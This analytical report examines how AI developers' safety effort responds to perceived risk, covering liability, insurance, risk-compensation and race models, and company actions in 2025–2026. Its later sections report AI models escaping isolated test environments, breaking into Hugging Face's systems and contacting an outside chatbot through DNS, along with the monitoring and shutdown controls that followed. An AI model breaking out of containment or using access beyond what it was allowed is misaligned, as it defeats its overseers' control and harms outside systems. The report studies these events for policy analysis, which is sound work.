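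A firm's assets limit what it can pay. If a company worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, it can pay for at most 5% of that harm, however strict the law. Trout judged in 2025 that the largest technology companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover, but that many AI startups probably could not. Trout concluded that firms' limited ability to pay was a smaller problem than the race for market share. But for harm far above $20 billion, it could matter even for the largest companies.

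Moving liability from one company to another may achieve little. Tsoy finds that if a regulator splits existing liability between the provider and the agencies, safety investment does not change, because the provider recovers its share through higher fees. Adding new liability makes safety training more valuable, but it also makes the business less profitable, which reduces investment. If training cannot prevent most of the accidents, the lower profitability can outweigh the added value of training, and safety investment falls.

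Damages paid after a catastrophe come too late. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes that developers deposit money before deploying AGI and lose it if they deploy without independent safety certification, whether or not anything goes wrong. Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and the second company would get 20% of its value. The leader then deploys if AGI is worth at least $18.5 billion. By the paper's formula, a $20 billion deposit raises that threshold only to $22.2 billion. The deposit would therefore have to be far larger to stop a company that expects AGI to be worth trillions. The certifier would also need tests that can identify an unsafe system.

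### Compulsory insurance

Insurance replaces a possible future loss with a premium that the developer pays every year, including years without accidents. If the insurer can observe safety effort and charges less for more of it, the developer has a reason to maintain that effort even if its managers think an accident is unlikely. The insurer can also inspect the developer or refuse to cover it until it adopts certain safeguards.

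The obvious objection to insurance is moral hazard, since an insured developer has less to lose from an accident. Trout reports that insurance sometimes led to more small, frequent pollution but appears to have reduced catastrophic kinds, such as leaks from storage tanks. Insurers have more reason to watch a customer closely when a single claim could cost them a lot of money.

Trout therefore argues for requiring only the few most advanced developers to insure against named catastrophes, with at least about $2 billion of cover each. He opposes a broad requirement with low limits because it would mostly cover minor errors that the market already handles. Under his proposal, developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Ideally they would own the insurer jointly, as nuclear operators do with one of theirs, so that each would have a financial interest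 in the others' safety.

Such cover would be expensive and might not exist without government pressure. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects premiums of roughly 6% to 10% of the policy limit for cover of a few hundred million dollars. At that rate, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Insurers would probably not offer cover much above $500 million. Since liability insurance pays only what the developer legally owes, it cannot make up for weak liability law.

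Insurers may also misjudge the risk. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one well enough to set accurate premiums. Trout replies that insurers could still base premiums on the size of a company's operations and require particular safeguards. But the cases in Trout's review show that insurers, too, react to recent events. They failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which affordable terrorism cover became scarce. In calmer periods, competition for customers can lead them to underprice risk and relax the safeguards they require. Insurance could therefore reproduce the cycle it is meant to prevent, although Trout expects this to happen less where one insurer dominates the market.

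### Commitments tied to capability

Developers can also promise to add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as when tests suggest it could help a novice build a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues call these "if-then" commitments. Because a test result triggers the safeguard, nobody has to be harmed first, and a long period without incidents is not a reason under the policy to drop it. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, many of which contain such conditions.

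The frameworks differ in which risks they cover, where they set thresholds and what a company must do when its model reaches one. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well the frameworks work in practice. A company may also fail to notice that its model has reached a threshold because its tests underestimate the model, or it may set the threshold so high that it rarely applies.

Most of these commitments are voluntary, so the company can rewrite them. Suppose that keeping a promise to delay a release would cost a company $30 million in profit and reduce expected harm by $100 million. If the company bears 5% of the harm, it gains only $5 million from the delay, so keeping the promise leaves it $25 million worse off, even though society gains $70 million. Competitors who make no such promise add to the pressure to break it. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these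 practices into legal requirements, which would make them harder to abandon but would also bring back the costs and delays of regulation.

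## How safer systems change what developers release

A developer that keeps up its safety effort can still lose a safety gain if it responds by releasing riskier systems. Like Peltzman's driver, who goes faster in a safer car, it takes more risk because of the added safety, and the total risk can return to its earlier level or rise above it.

### A model in which safety work backfires

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a simple model of this response. Other people first do some amount of safety work, S. A single developer then decides what to release, and does no safety work of its own, so crowding out cannot occur. C measures how capable the released system is and how widely the developer deploys it. A release either causes a catastrophe or does no harm, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is

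exp(−C/S).

The developer's payoff is zero after a catastrophe and C + k otherwise, where k is the value it places on life without the risky system. C = 0 stands for the most capable release that carries no risk, so a developer that chooses zero may still sell products.

A small increase in C raises the payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer keeps raising C until the two rates are equal, which gives

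C = S − k,

or zero if S is less than k.

When k = 1, the developer releases nothing risky at S = 1, and survival is certain. At S = 2, it chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. At S = 4, with four times as much safety work as at S = 1, it chooses C = 3, and the chance of survival falls to 47%, which makes a catastrophe more likely than not.

When S doubles from 2 to 4, the developer could double C from 1 to 2 and keep survival at 61%, which would completely offset the safety gain. But at C = 2, more capability still raises the payoff at a rate of one third and lowers survival at a rate of only one quarter, so the developer goes on to C = 3. Trammell compares safety work to an invention that makes carrots cheaper. Shoppers will probably buy more carrots, but they may buy fewer potatoes. In this comparison, carrots represent capability and potatoes represent survival.

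If k is zero, meaning the developer considers life without the system as bad as a catastrophe, the developer's response exactly offsets any safety work by others, so the chance of survival stays at 37%. If k is negative, safety work raises the chance of survival, but from a very low level.

The developer in this model makes no mistake by its own values, since its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.21 to 1.89 as S goes from 1 to 2 to 4. But those values are extreme. At S = 4, the developer accepts a 53% chance of catastrophe for a system it values three times as much as life without the system.

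How far survival falls as safety work increases also depends on the formula. If the chance of survival is 1 − C²/S instead, with k still equal to 1, survival falls much less, from 89% at S = 1 to 80% at S = 5 and 75% at S = 16, when the developer makes its best choice.

### When there is little left to gain

The model so far lets the developer gain from ever more capability. In practice customers may want no more of it, or a stronger system may cost more than it earns. Trammell therefore adds an upper limit to C. With a limit of 3, the results change once S passes 4:

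| Safety work, S | C without a limit | Survival | C with a limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 5 | 43% | 3 | 61% |
| 12 | 11 | 40% | 3 | 78% |

With the limit, survival follows a U shape. Safety work lowers survival until the developer has released all it wants to. After that, each further improvement raises survival, because additional releases no longer offset it. Survival recovers slowly, returning to 99% only when S reaches about 300.

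Aviation is Trammell's example of the U shape. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Safer aircraft first made flying common, and later made each flight much less likely to crash. Airlines would now gain little from recklessness beyond saving a few minutes and making tickets slightly cheaper.

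Trammell concludes that developers are likely to more than offset safety improvements, raising overall risk, if they prefer having no system to a catastrophe and safety concerns are keeping the developer's payoff far below what it could otherwise be. He expects a partial offset in most cases, because the second condition often fails. Releases also take time to catch up with safety work, and risk is lower in the meantime. This delay makes the response hard to measure, because a safety paper published last month will not have changed anyone's release plans yet.

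Safety work is harder to offset when it applies only to the system a developer was already going to release than when it also makes the next, more dangerous system acceptable. At S = 2, the developer releases C = 1 with a 61% chance of survival. An improvement that works for any system lets the developer release one with a higher C, as the table shows. But if a fix halves the exponent C/S only for systems up to C = 1, the developer still does best at C = 1, and survival rises to 78%. Survival also rises to 78% if S rises to 4 and the law limits C to 1.

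### Safe enough for the firm but not for the public

In Trammell's model, the developer itself suffers the catastrophe. Guest and colleagues add harm to others that the developer does not bear. In their account, a badly aligned system stays unreleased because even a selfish developer fears the consequences, or because the system is too unreliable to be useful. A very well aligned system is safe to release. Between the two is a "dangerous valley", where a system may be safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it but too dangerous for society to benefit.

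In an invented example, releasing a system would earn a firm $2 billion and benefit society as a whole by $6 billion, including the firm's profit. A catastrophe would cost the firm $10 billion and society as a whole $200 billion. The firm gains on average from a release if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%, but society gains only if it is below 3%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Does the firm release? | Expected net benefit to society |
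|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 0 |
| 10% | Yes | −$14 billion |
| 2% | Yes | +$2 billion |

Alignment work that cuts the risk from 30% to 10% makes society $14 billion worse off, even though the system is three times safer. Cutting the risk further, to 2%, makes the whole programme worthwhile. Society loses in the middle row, where the risk is 10%, because the developer doesn't bear all the harm, whereas in Trammell's model the probability of survival can fall even when the developer does.

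The valley narrows if the firm's incentives move closer to society's. Guest and colleagues mention a "windfall clause", under which developers give away profits above a very high threshold. If such a clause took half of the firm's profit in the example, the firm would release the system only if the risk were below 10%. Liability alone would close the valley only if the firm had to bear about $67 billion of the harm instead of $10 billion. Guest and colleagues also propose licences that let a regulator block a release, and tighter security to stop a more reckless group from stealing and deploying a system.

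Regulators can end up in the valley as well. Anyone who influences a release, including other researchers and the public, may drop their opposition when a system becomes somewhat safer. A developer can also enter the valley by accident if it underestimates the risk.

### Races between rivals

A developer with competitors has another reason to turn safety into capability, because otherwise a rival may win. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to use a dangerous technology, such as an AI weapon. Their knowledge grows over time, and a state that reaches the highest of three levels can use the technology without risk. Before then, each state can wait or use the most powerful version it can build. At the second level, it can also use a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster harms both states equally. The harm from losing the race is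 a fraction of the harm from a disaster, and the paper calls this fraction enmity. At an enmity of 0.3, a state considers defeat 30% as bad as disaster.

The table below shows the chance that the race ends in disaster if one state starts a step ahead. The figures are calculated from the paper's rules and example values, in which each use of the weaker version carries a 5% risk. They apply if the states settle on the safest pattern of behaviour that neither would want to abandon alone.

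| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | Total risk at enmity 0.3 | Total risk at enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4% | 24% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |

A safety improvement backfires between mild rivals because they respond by holding back less. At an enmity of 0.3 and a risk of 22%, both states wait while one is ahead, and both use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. When the risk falls to 18%, the leader uses the weaker version at once, and both use the most powerful version if they draw level. At 16%, neither holds back at any stage. The same improvement works between bitter rivals because they already use their most powerful versions at all three risk levels.

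This doesn't make enmity desirable, because in the model more of it never lowers the risk and often raises it. Mild rivals who start at 22% have more to lose from a safety improvement because their caution was protecting them. Even if the risk of the most powerful version fell almost to 5%, their total risk would be about 5%, slightly above where it began. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes wait to share safety results until they would substantially reduce the danger, or could work on making less powerful versions safer so that states choose those instead.

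Other researchers doubt that safety improvements often raise total risk. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive version of a related model. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains that competition can cancel the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough because each company accepts more risk to outperform the others. But the group considers a net increase in risk highly unlikely in practice. In this model, total risk rises only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins.

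The model also has a performance limit, beyond which greater capability is too expensive. Companies that ignore safety are already at the limit, so any safety improvement lowers the risk. Companies that care somewhat about safety operate below it and can offset small improvements by making their systems more capable. Once an improvement is large enough to bring them to the limit, further improvements lower the risk. Trammell's upper limit on C works the same way. But the limit could move if safety research helps engineers build more capable systems.

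### Two kinds of safety progress

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which cites the 2022 draft of the Stafford paper, models a race between two firms. The model's safety threshold is the level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. Each firm can advance at full speed or pace itself to stay level with the threshold.

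Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks as its rival advances. In the simplest case, the hazard rate above the threshold is a constant λ, and the outcomes are:

- **Racing:** if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a permanent agreement to pace themselves.
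- **Either:** between the two limits, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects from the other.
- **Pacing:** if λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and a race at all costs is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard rate of 1.2, the chance of disaster is 70% in each period above the threshold, but the firms can avoid this risk entirely by pacing themselves. If better safeguards cut the rate to 0.4, the chance falls to 33%, but the firms now race and face that risk. If safety research speeds up instead, to 85% of the firms' top speed, the limits fall to 0.15 and 0.3, and the firms can sustain pacing even at a hazard rate of 0.4.

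Safety progress that makes recklessness less deadly weakens firms' restraint, while progress that raises the safe level of capability faster strengthens it, because firms give up less by waiting. The distinction is useful, but real safety research often does both, and no firm can observe the safe level as precisely as the model assumes.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race to AGI in which the decision to deploy depends on the chance that AGI is safe, but not on how much damage a catastrophe would do. Safer systems can therefore change whether the leader deploys. In the earlier example, where AGI had a 90% chance of being safe, the leader deployed if AGI was worth at least $18.5 billion. At a 50% chance, the paper's formula raises that threshold to $33 billion. If AGI is worth $25 billion, the leader deploys at 90% but not at 50%, so the improvement creates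 a 10% chance of disaster where there was none. If AGI is worth $1 trillion, the leader deploys either way, and the improvement cuts the risk from 50% to 10%.

Gan shows how little safety work can achieve if the race continues. In his calibration with three companies, raising each company's share of computing power for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. A common limit on capability research lowers it to about 4%. The 75% starting figure comes from a scenario and is not an estimate of the actual risk. If only one company slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop. Gan expects the accord will not slow the race, because each company gains as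 much from speed as before.

### Whether developers were holding back

The main objection to Trammell's model is that it requires what one critic called "meaningful restraint" from developers. Developers who already release everything they can are at the model's upper limit, so safety work cannot lead them to release more and only reduces the risk. The critic saw little restraint in 2024 and thought there might never be any.

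Trammell largely agreed about the present. AI systems were then neither very capable nor very dangerous, so safety concerns were not holding developers back much. He expected this to change if companies could build systems that offered enormous benefits along with large risks. Developers would then have strong reasons both to release and to wait, and an improvement in safety could lead them to release. He suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method based on people's ratings of a model's answers, might be an early case, because it makes models more reliable and may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

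The critic added that even if developers generally showed restraint, the greatest danger might come from the developer most optimistic about the risk. Research that helps developers agree on how dangerous their systems are would then reduce risk, because it would make the optimist more cautious. Much of what people call safety work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, is partly research of this kind. Such research changes perceived risk without making the system safer, so it gives a developer reason to release more only if the results are reassuring.

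By late 2026, developers were showing more restraint about releasing models, which safer systems could lead them to relax. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. According to more than two dozen sources, the companies had struggled to make these models safe enough to release, and many employees no longer believed they could. The models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

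Trammell described this situation. The unreleased models are clearly valuable, since one of them produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. If safety concerns are keeping these models off the market, a new safeguard could lead to their release. The public would then have safer versions of much more capable systems, and the total risk could rise or fall.

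But the report is better evidence that a gap exists than of what causes it. Employees who are worried about safety may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter, and several told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". Neither statement shows how much revenue either company has given up. Anthropic's November pause on releasing new advanced models is stronger evidence because it affects what the company can sell.

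### Other reasons to keep a model internal

Developers would have unreleased models even if they cared nothing about safety. Testing a model and turning it into a product takes time, so a company's strongest internal model is usually more capable than the one it sells. The faster capabilities improve, the larger this gap becomes, even if the delay stays the same.

A developer might also hold back its largest model because serving customers and doing research require the same chips. Suppose a company uses half of its chips to serve customers, and its new model needs four times as much computing power per request. Serving the same customers with the new model would take twice as many chips as the company owns. It might release a smaller model and use the large one for its own research, and it could truthfully say that the large one was not ready for the public.

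Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens when a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model. The longer the firm delays, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival notices and responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain when the danger is moderate. A large stock of unreleased models could therefore be a sign of racing rather than caution.

Cheaper chips make a deployment response harder to recognise, because developers will build more capable systems even if safety has not improved. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, companies buy more performance and more safety when computing power gets cheaper. Whether their systems become safer depends on how much harder it gets to make them safe as performance rises. If developers release more capable systems after a safety advance, that is therefore weak evidence that the advance was the cause.

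The changes that precede a release can indicate why a developer delayed it. If the developer lacked computing power, the release should follow new data centres or cheaper ways of running the model. New safeguards or better test results should precede the release if safety was the obstacle, even when computing power is as scarce as before. A release that follows none of these changes might be a response to a competitor.

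Unreleased models can also cause harm. Mills reports that they caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Fudenberg and Koh's analysis leaves out this risk because they assume that an AI system creates risk only once the firm deploys it.

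Trammell's model likewise assumes that a developer who releases nothing risky faces no risk. If internal use alone carries as much risk as a release of C = 0.5, survival at S = 1 is 61% instead of 100%. It is still 61% at S = 2, where the developer chooses C = 1, and falls to 47% only at S = 4. Safety work can still lower survival, but by less, because survival was already below 100% when the developer kept the model internal. Safety work also makes the models the developer already uses safer, whether or not it releases them.

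## What firms have done after accidents and in quiet periods

If firms respond to danger as people respond to the prevalence of a disease, their safety effort should rise after a serious accident and fall again when nothing else goes wrong. Researchers have tested this on coal mines and drug companies, which leave detailed records. The evidence on AI developers consists of scattered decisions, most of which the companies announced themselves.

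### Coal mines near a disaster

Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, used quarterly records of US underground coal mines from 2000 to 2014. Five accidents killed at least five people each: two in West Virginia and one each in Kentucky, Utah and Alabama. The researchers excluded the five mines where these accidents happened, because physical damage alone could have lowered output there, and studied the other mines in the same states. They compared each mine with its own usual record and allowed for changes that affected mines nationwide in the same quarter.

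In the second year after a disaster, these mines produced 11% less coal per hour of work. Less severe accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 83%. The abstract of another version by Gowrisankaran and colleagues gives a range of 18% to 80% for these declines. Affected states also had about 280 more coal mining managers than usual, an increase of over 40%, so mines probably hired more supervisors rather than just working more slowly. The manager figure covers only four of the disasters and includes surface mines.

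The fall in deaths is doubtful, because deaths in these states were below normal by a similar margin in the years before a disaster. Less severe accidents showed no such pattern, but their fall was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared mines within 200 kilometres of a disaster instead of mines in the same state. The study also covers only five disasters. It calculates its margins of error as if each mine were separate evidence, even though all the mines in a state were reacting to the same event, so the results probably look more precise than they are.

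Gowrisankaran and colleagues assume that a disaster makes the next accident more costly for a mine. Public anger could lead to harsher penalties, managers and workers could start to think accidents are more likely, or inspectors could visit more often. Inspections and fines did not increase at the neighbouring mines, so the remaining explanations are anger and changed beliefs. In the earlier calculations for a developer, anger would raise L, the loss the firm expects to bear, while changed beliefs would raise the perceived hazard. Both lead to more effort, and the two can't be distinguished using the mining data.

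Mines reacted much less to a single death on their own premises than to a disaster at another company's mine. In the year after a death, inspectors visited 30% more often and cited 33% more violations. Less severe accidents fell by 14%, but the researchers found no significant change in severe accidents or output. An earlier version of the work, *Fatalities and Disasters in Coal Mining* (2014), found no change in accident rates after a death and some evidence of higher productivity, so the 14% fall may depend on the method. Publicity could explain why disasters elsewhere had more effect. Web searches for mining accidents rose most in the states where the disasters happened.

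The safety gain does not seem to have lasted. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found no long-run fall in any type of accident, though output per hour may have stayed lower. Because there were so few disasters, they could have missed a small permanent effect.

Laws can keep safety effort up after attention fades. Congress passed major mine safety laws in 1952, 1969 and 1977, each after a disaster that killed dozens of miners. The study could not detect the effect of a nationwide law, because such a law would change every mine's behaviour at once.

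### Drug companies after a serious error

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) followed all the companies that introduced an approved drug in the United States between 1997 and 2004. Of these 146 companies, 48 made a serious error, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. Serious errors included withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to get a drug approved by regulators, and having to add a new boxed warning to a drug's label.

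After an error, companies applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles about new clinical trials. The researchers interpret this as a shift of attention from innovation to safety. The shift weakened over time, and they argue that the return to other priorities led to further errors.

The prevalence response would produce this cycle, but so could other causes. The reasons the researchers give for why firms forget include staff turnover, reorganisation, new leadership, pressure from investors and complacency after a long period without errors. Only complacency involves a fall in perceived risk. If the people who remember an accident leave, safety work can decline even if the remaining staff think the risk is high.

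The measures are also indirect. A regulator that demands a new warning may also demand more trials, whatever the company's managers believe. A company that has just lost a profitable drug may apply for fewer patents because it has less money. More testing also may not reduce harm to patients.

Both studies examine what happens after an accident, when the underlying hazard may hardly have changed, so they don't show how firms respond when a new safeguard makes their work safer.

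### Two occasions when OpenAI saw less risk

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse. It released progressively larger versions, then the full model in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The disease model would predict this wider release after a period with little apparent misuse.

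Nine months without a serious incident was a short record. By the method behind the rule of three, it does not rule out a monthly risk as high as 28%. The public also had only the smaller versions during that time. OpenAI had other reasons to release the full model. It had decided months earlier on a staged release, and other researchers had already built comparable models, so withholding its own would have prevented less harm.

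An October 2025 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is closer to risk compensation. According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, he wrote that OpenAI could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" because it had mitigated serious mental health problems and had new tools. ChatGPT would get more personality, and from December verified adults could generate erotica. Altman said the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. The restrictions were part of OpenAI's safety effort because OpenAI gave up features to impose them, and better safeguards seemed to make some of them unnecessary.

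Relaxing the restrictions would not necessarily have raised the total risk. If the new tools reliably identified vulnerable users, those users could have been safer than under a blanket restriction, while everyone else got a better product. But Altman gave no figures in his statement for how far the risk had fallen. Two months earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide had sued OpenAI.

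OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the change. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) recalls in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* that in August Altman was proud that the company had refused to add a "sex bot avatar", but admitted that it was sometimes tempted by features that would increase revenue. Axios noted that the change could attract paying subscribers, and that Elon Musk's rival chatbot, Grok, already offered companions for sexual role-play.

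OpenAI gave users more choice over ChatGPT's tone in November 2025 but did not release the planned erotica in December. That month Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on improving the core product, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout*. In March 2026 the company postponed the feature again, citing more urgent upgrades, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

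The release described in the October statement never happened, so counting the statement as a deployment response would have been a mistake. The chief executive thought the risk had fallen far enough, but other people with influence over the company disagreed or worried about its reputation.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

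On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). At that level, a model could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets with little guidance. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach.

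On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. It had also extended automatic monitoring from the runs it considered riskiest to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools. The company estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Outside experts estimated that investigating the hack had used a further $4 million to $15 million of computing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

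The breach was an observed incident, while the results on Astra pointed to harm that had not yet occurred. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. The timing partly supports this, because the company restricted risky runs straight after the breach but began monitoring all of Astra's tool use only after its announcement of 7 August. The breach and the Astra results therefore each seem to have led to a separate action.

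On 20 September a model in training found a gap in the rebuilt defences and sent questions to an outside chatbot through the system that translates internet names into addresses, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. The episode did far less damage than the July breach, but because it came only weeks after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, it was evidence that the company had overestimated them.

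During this pause OpenAI also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

The September incident is also a reason to judge safety effort by companies' actions as well as their rules. OpenAI's August rules required staff to halt a run if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. In September the monitor detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. Unless the alert had a lower priority, the company missed its own deadline.

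Many of the controls outlasted the pause. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage from training to release. 日本時事新聞 describes how advanced models now train without an internet connection, while OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the barriers. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company monitors all use of its advanced models in research and by its own staff, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI had also begun to admit outside assessors, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

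Seven weeks after a pause is too early to judge whether caution will fade. If it does, measures with high running costs will probably be cut back first. A network without internet access is expensive to build but may be fairly cheap for OpenAI to maintain. Monitoring that uses an extra fifth of the computing power costs money every day, and the company could reduce it quietly.

OpenAI became more cautious but still released Astra. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the model was on the market as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, five weeks after the warning about its cyber capability. OpenAI may have waited until its safeguards met its standard, or it may have set a standard it could meet quickly.

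Pressures other than perceived risk could also explain the pauses. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that several senior safety staff had recently left the company, and that the head of an AI safety nonprofit argued more researchers would have left without a pause. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. If it could use idle training chips to serve customers, it would have given up less than usual by pausing.

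Anthropic reacted differently to similar news. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic found that its own models had also broken into real systems during testing. In mid-August it still said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The incidents differed in that Anthropic had given its models internet access by mistake, whereas OpenAI's had broken out of isolation. Even so, the number of known incidents is not enough to predict what a developer will do. In November, however, Anthropic paused the general release of its new advanced models.

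### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers have also loosened safety promises without any sign that they thought the risk had fallen. OpenAI's 2025 safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards before the company releases a model with dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. OpenAI added that it would make any such change cautiously.

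A release of that kind would make the world more dangerous, so a simple prevalence response would lead OpenAI to increase its effort. But OpenAI might reduce its effort instead, for two reasons. Customers might move to the less restricted system, which would make caution more expensive. OpenAI's safeguards would also prevent less harm if criminals could already get the same help from the rival. The second reason resembles the fatalism in Kremer's model and could apply even to a company that cared only about the public.

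In its first safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

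In a post on the new policy, Anthropic (2026) did not claim that AI had become safer. It wrote that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. The tests could not show that the risk was high either, so the company had a weak case for persuading governments and other companies to act.

Anthropic expected safety to become more expensive. It had been able to afford its existing safeguards against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, but feared that a company acting alone might be unable to reach the next levels. Its example was a security standard designed to stop the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. An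 Anthropic executive told TIME that it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Competition therefore explains this change better than lower perceived risk does, though Anthropic was responding to competition it expected. The company concedes in its policy that the situation in which one developer pauses and the others race ahead "has not yet arisen". According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, many outsiders concluded that the company had broken its word.

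A company can drop a safety promise without cutting its safety effort. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but it said it would maintain or improve its existing weapons safeguards. It also added risk reports every three to six months and a list of public safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". Its pause in November came after it had given up the promise. Still, a binding promise could have stopped the company from cutting effort if the risk later seemed lower or competition grew fiercer.

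Anthropic also made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, so it would tighten its safeguards if rivals were careful. OpenAI's provision would loosen its safeguards if a rival were careless. Under either policy, a competitor's behaviour could change a company's safety effort even if the company's view of how dangerous its own models are stayed the same.

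### What companies publish about safety effort

These documents contain no regular figures for safety staff, spending or testing time. One of the most precise figures is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, but the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. The estimate covers only one kind of safety work, and the total computing power used for monitoring depends on how much work OpenAI monitors. News reports of departures identify the senior people who left, but not how many safety staff remained or whom the company hired.

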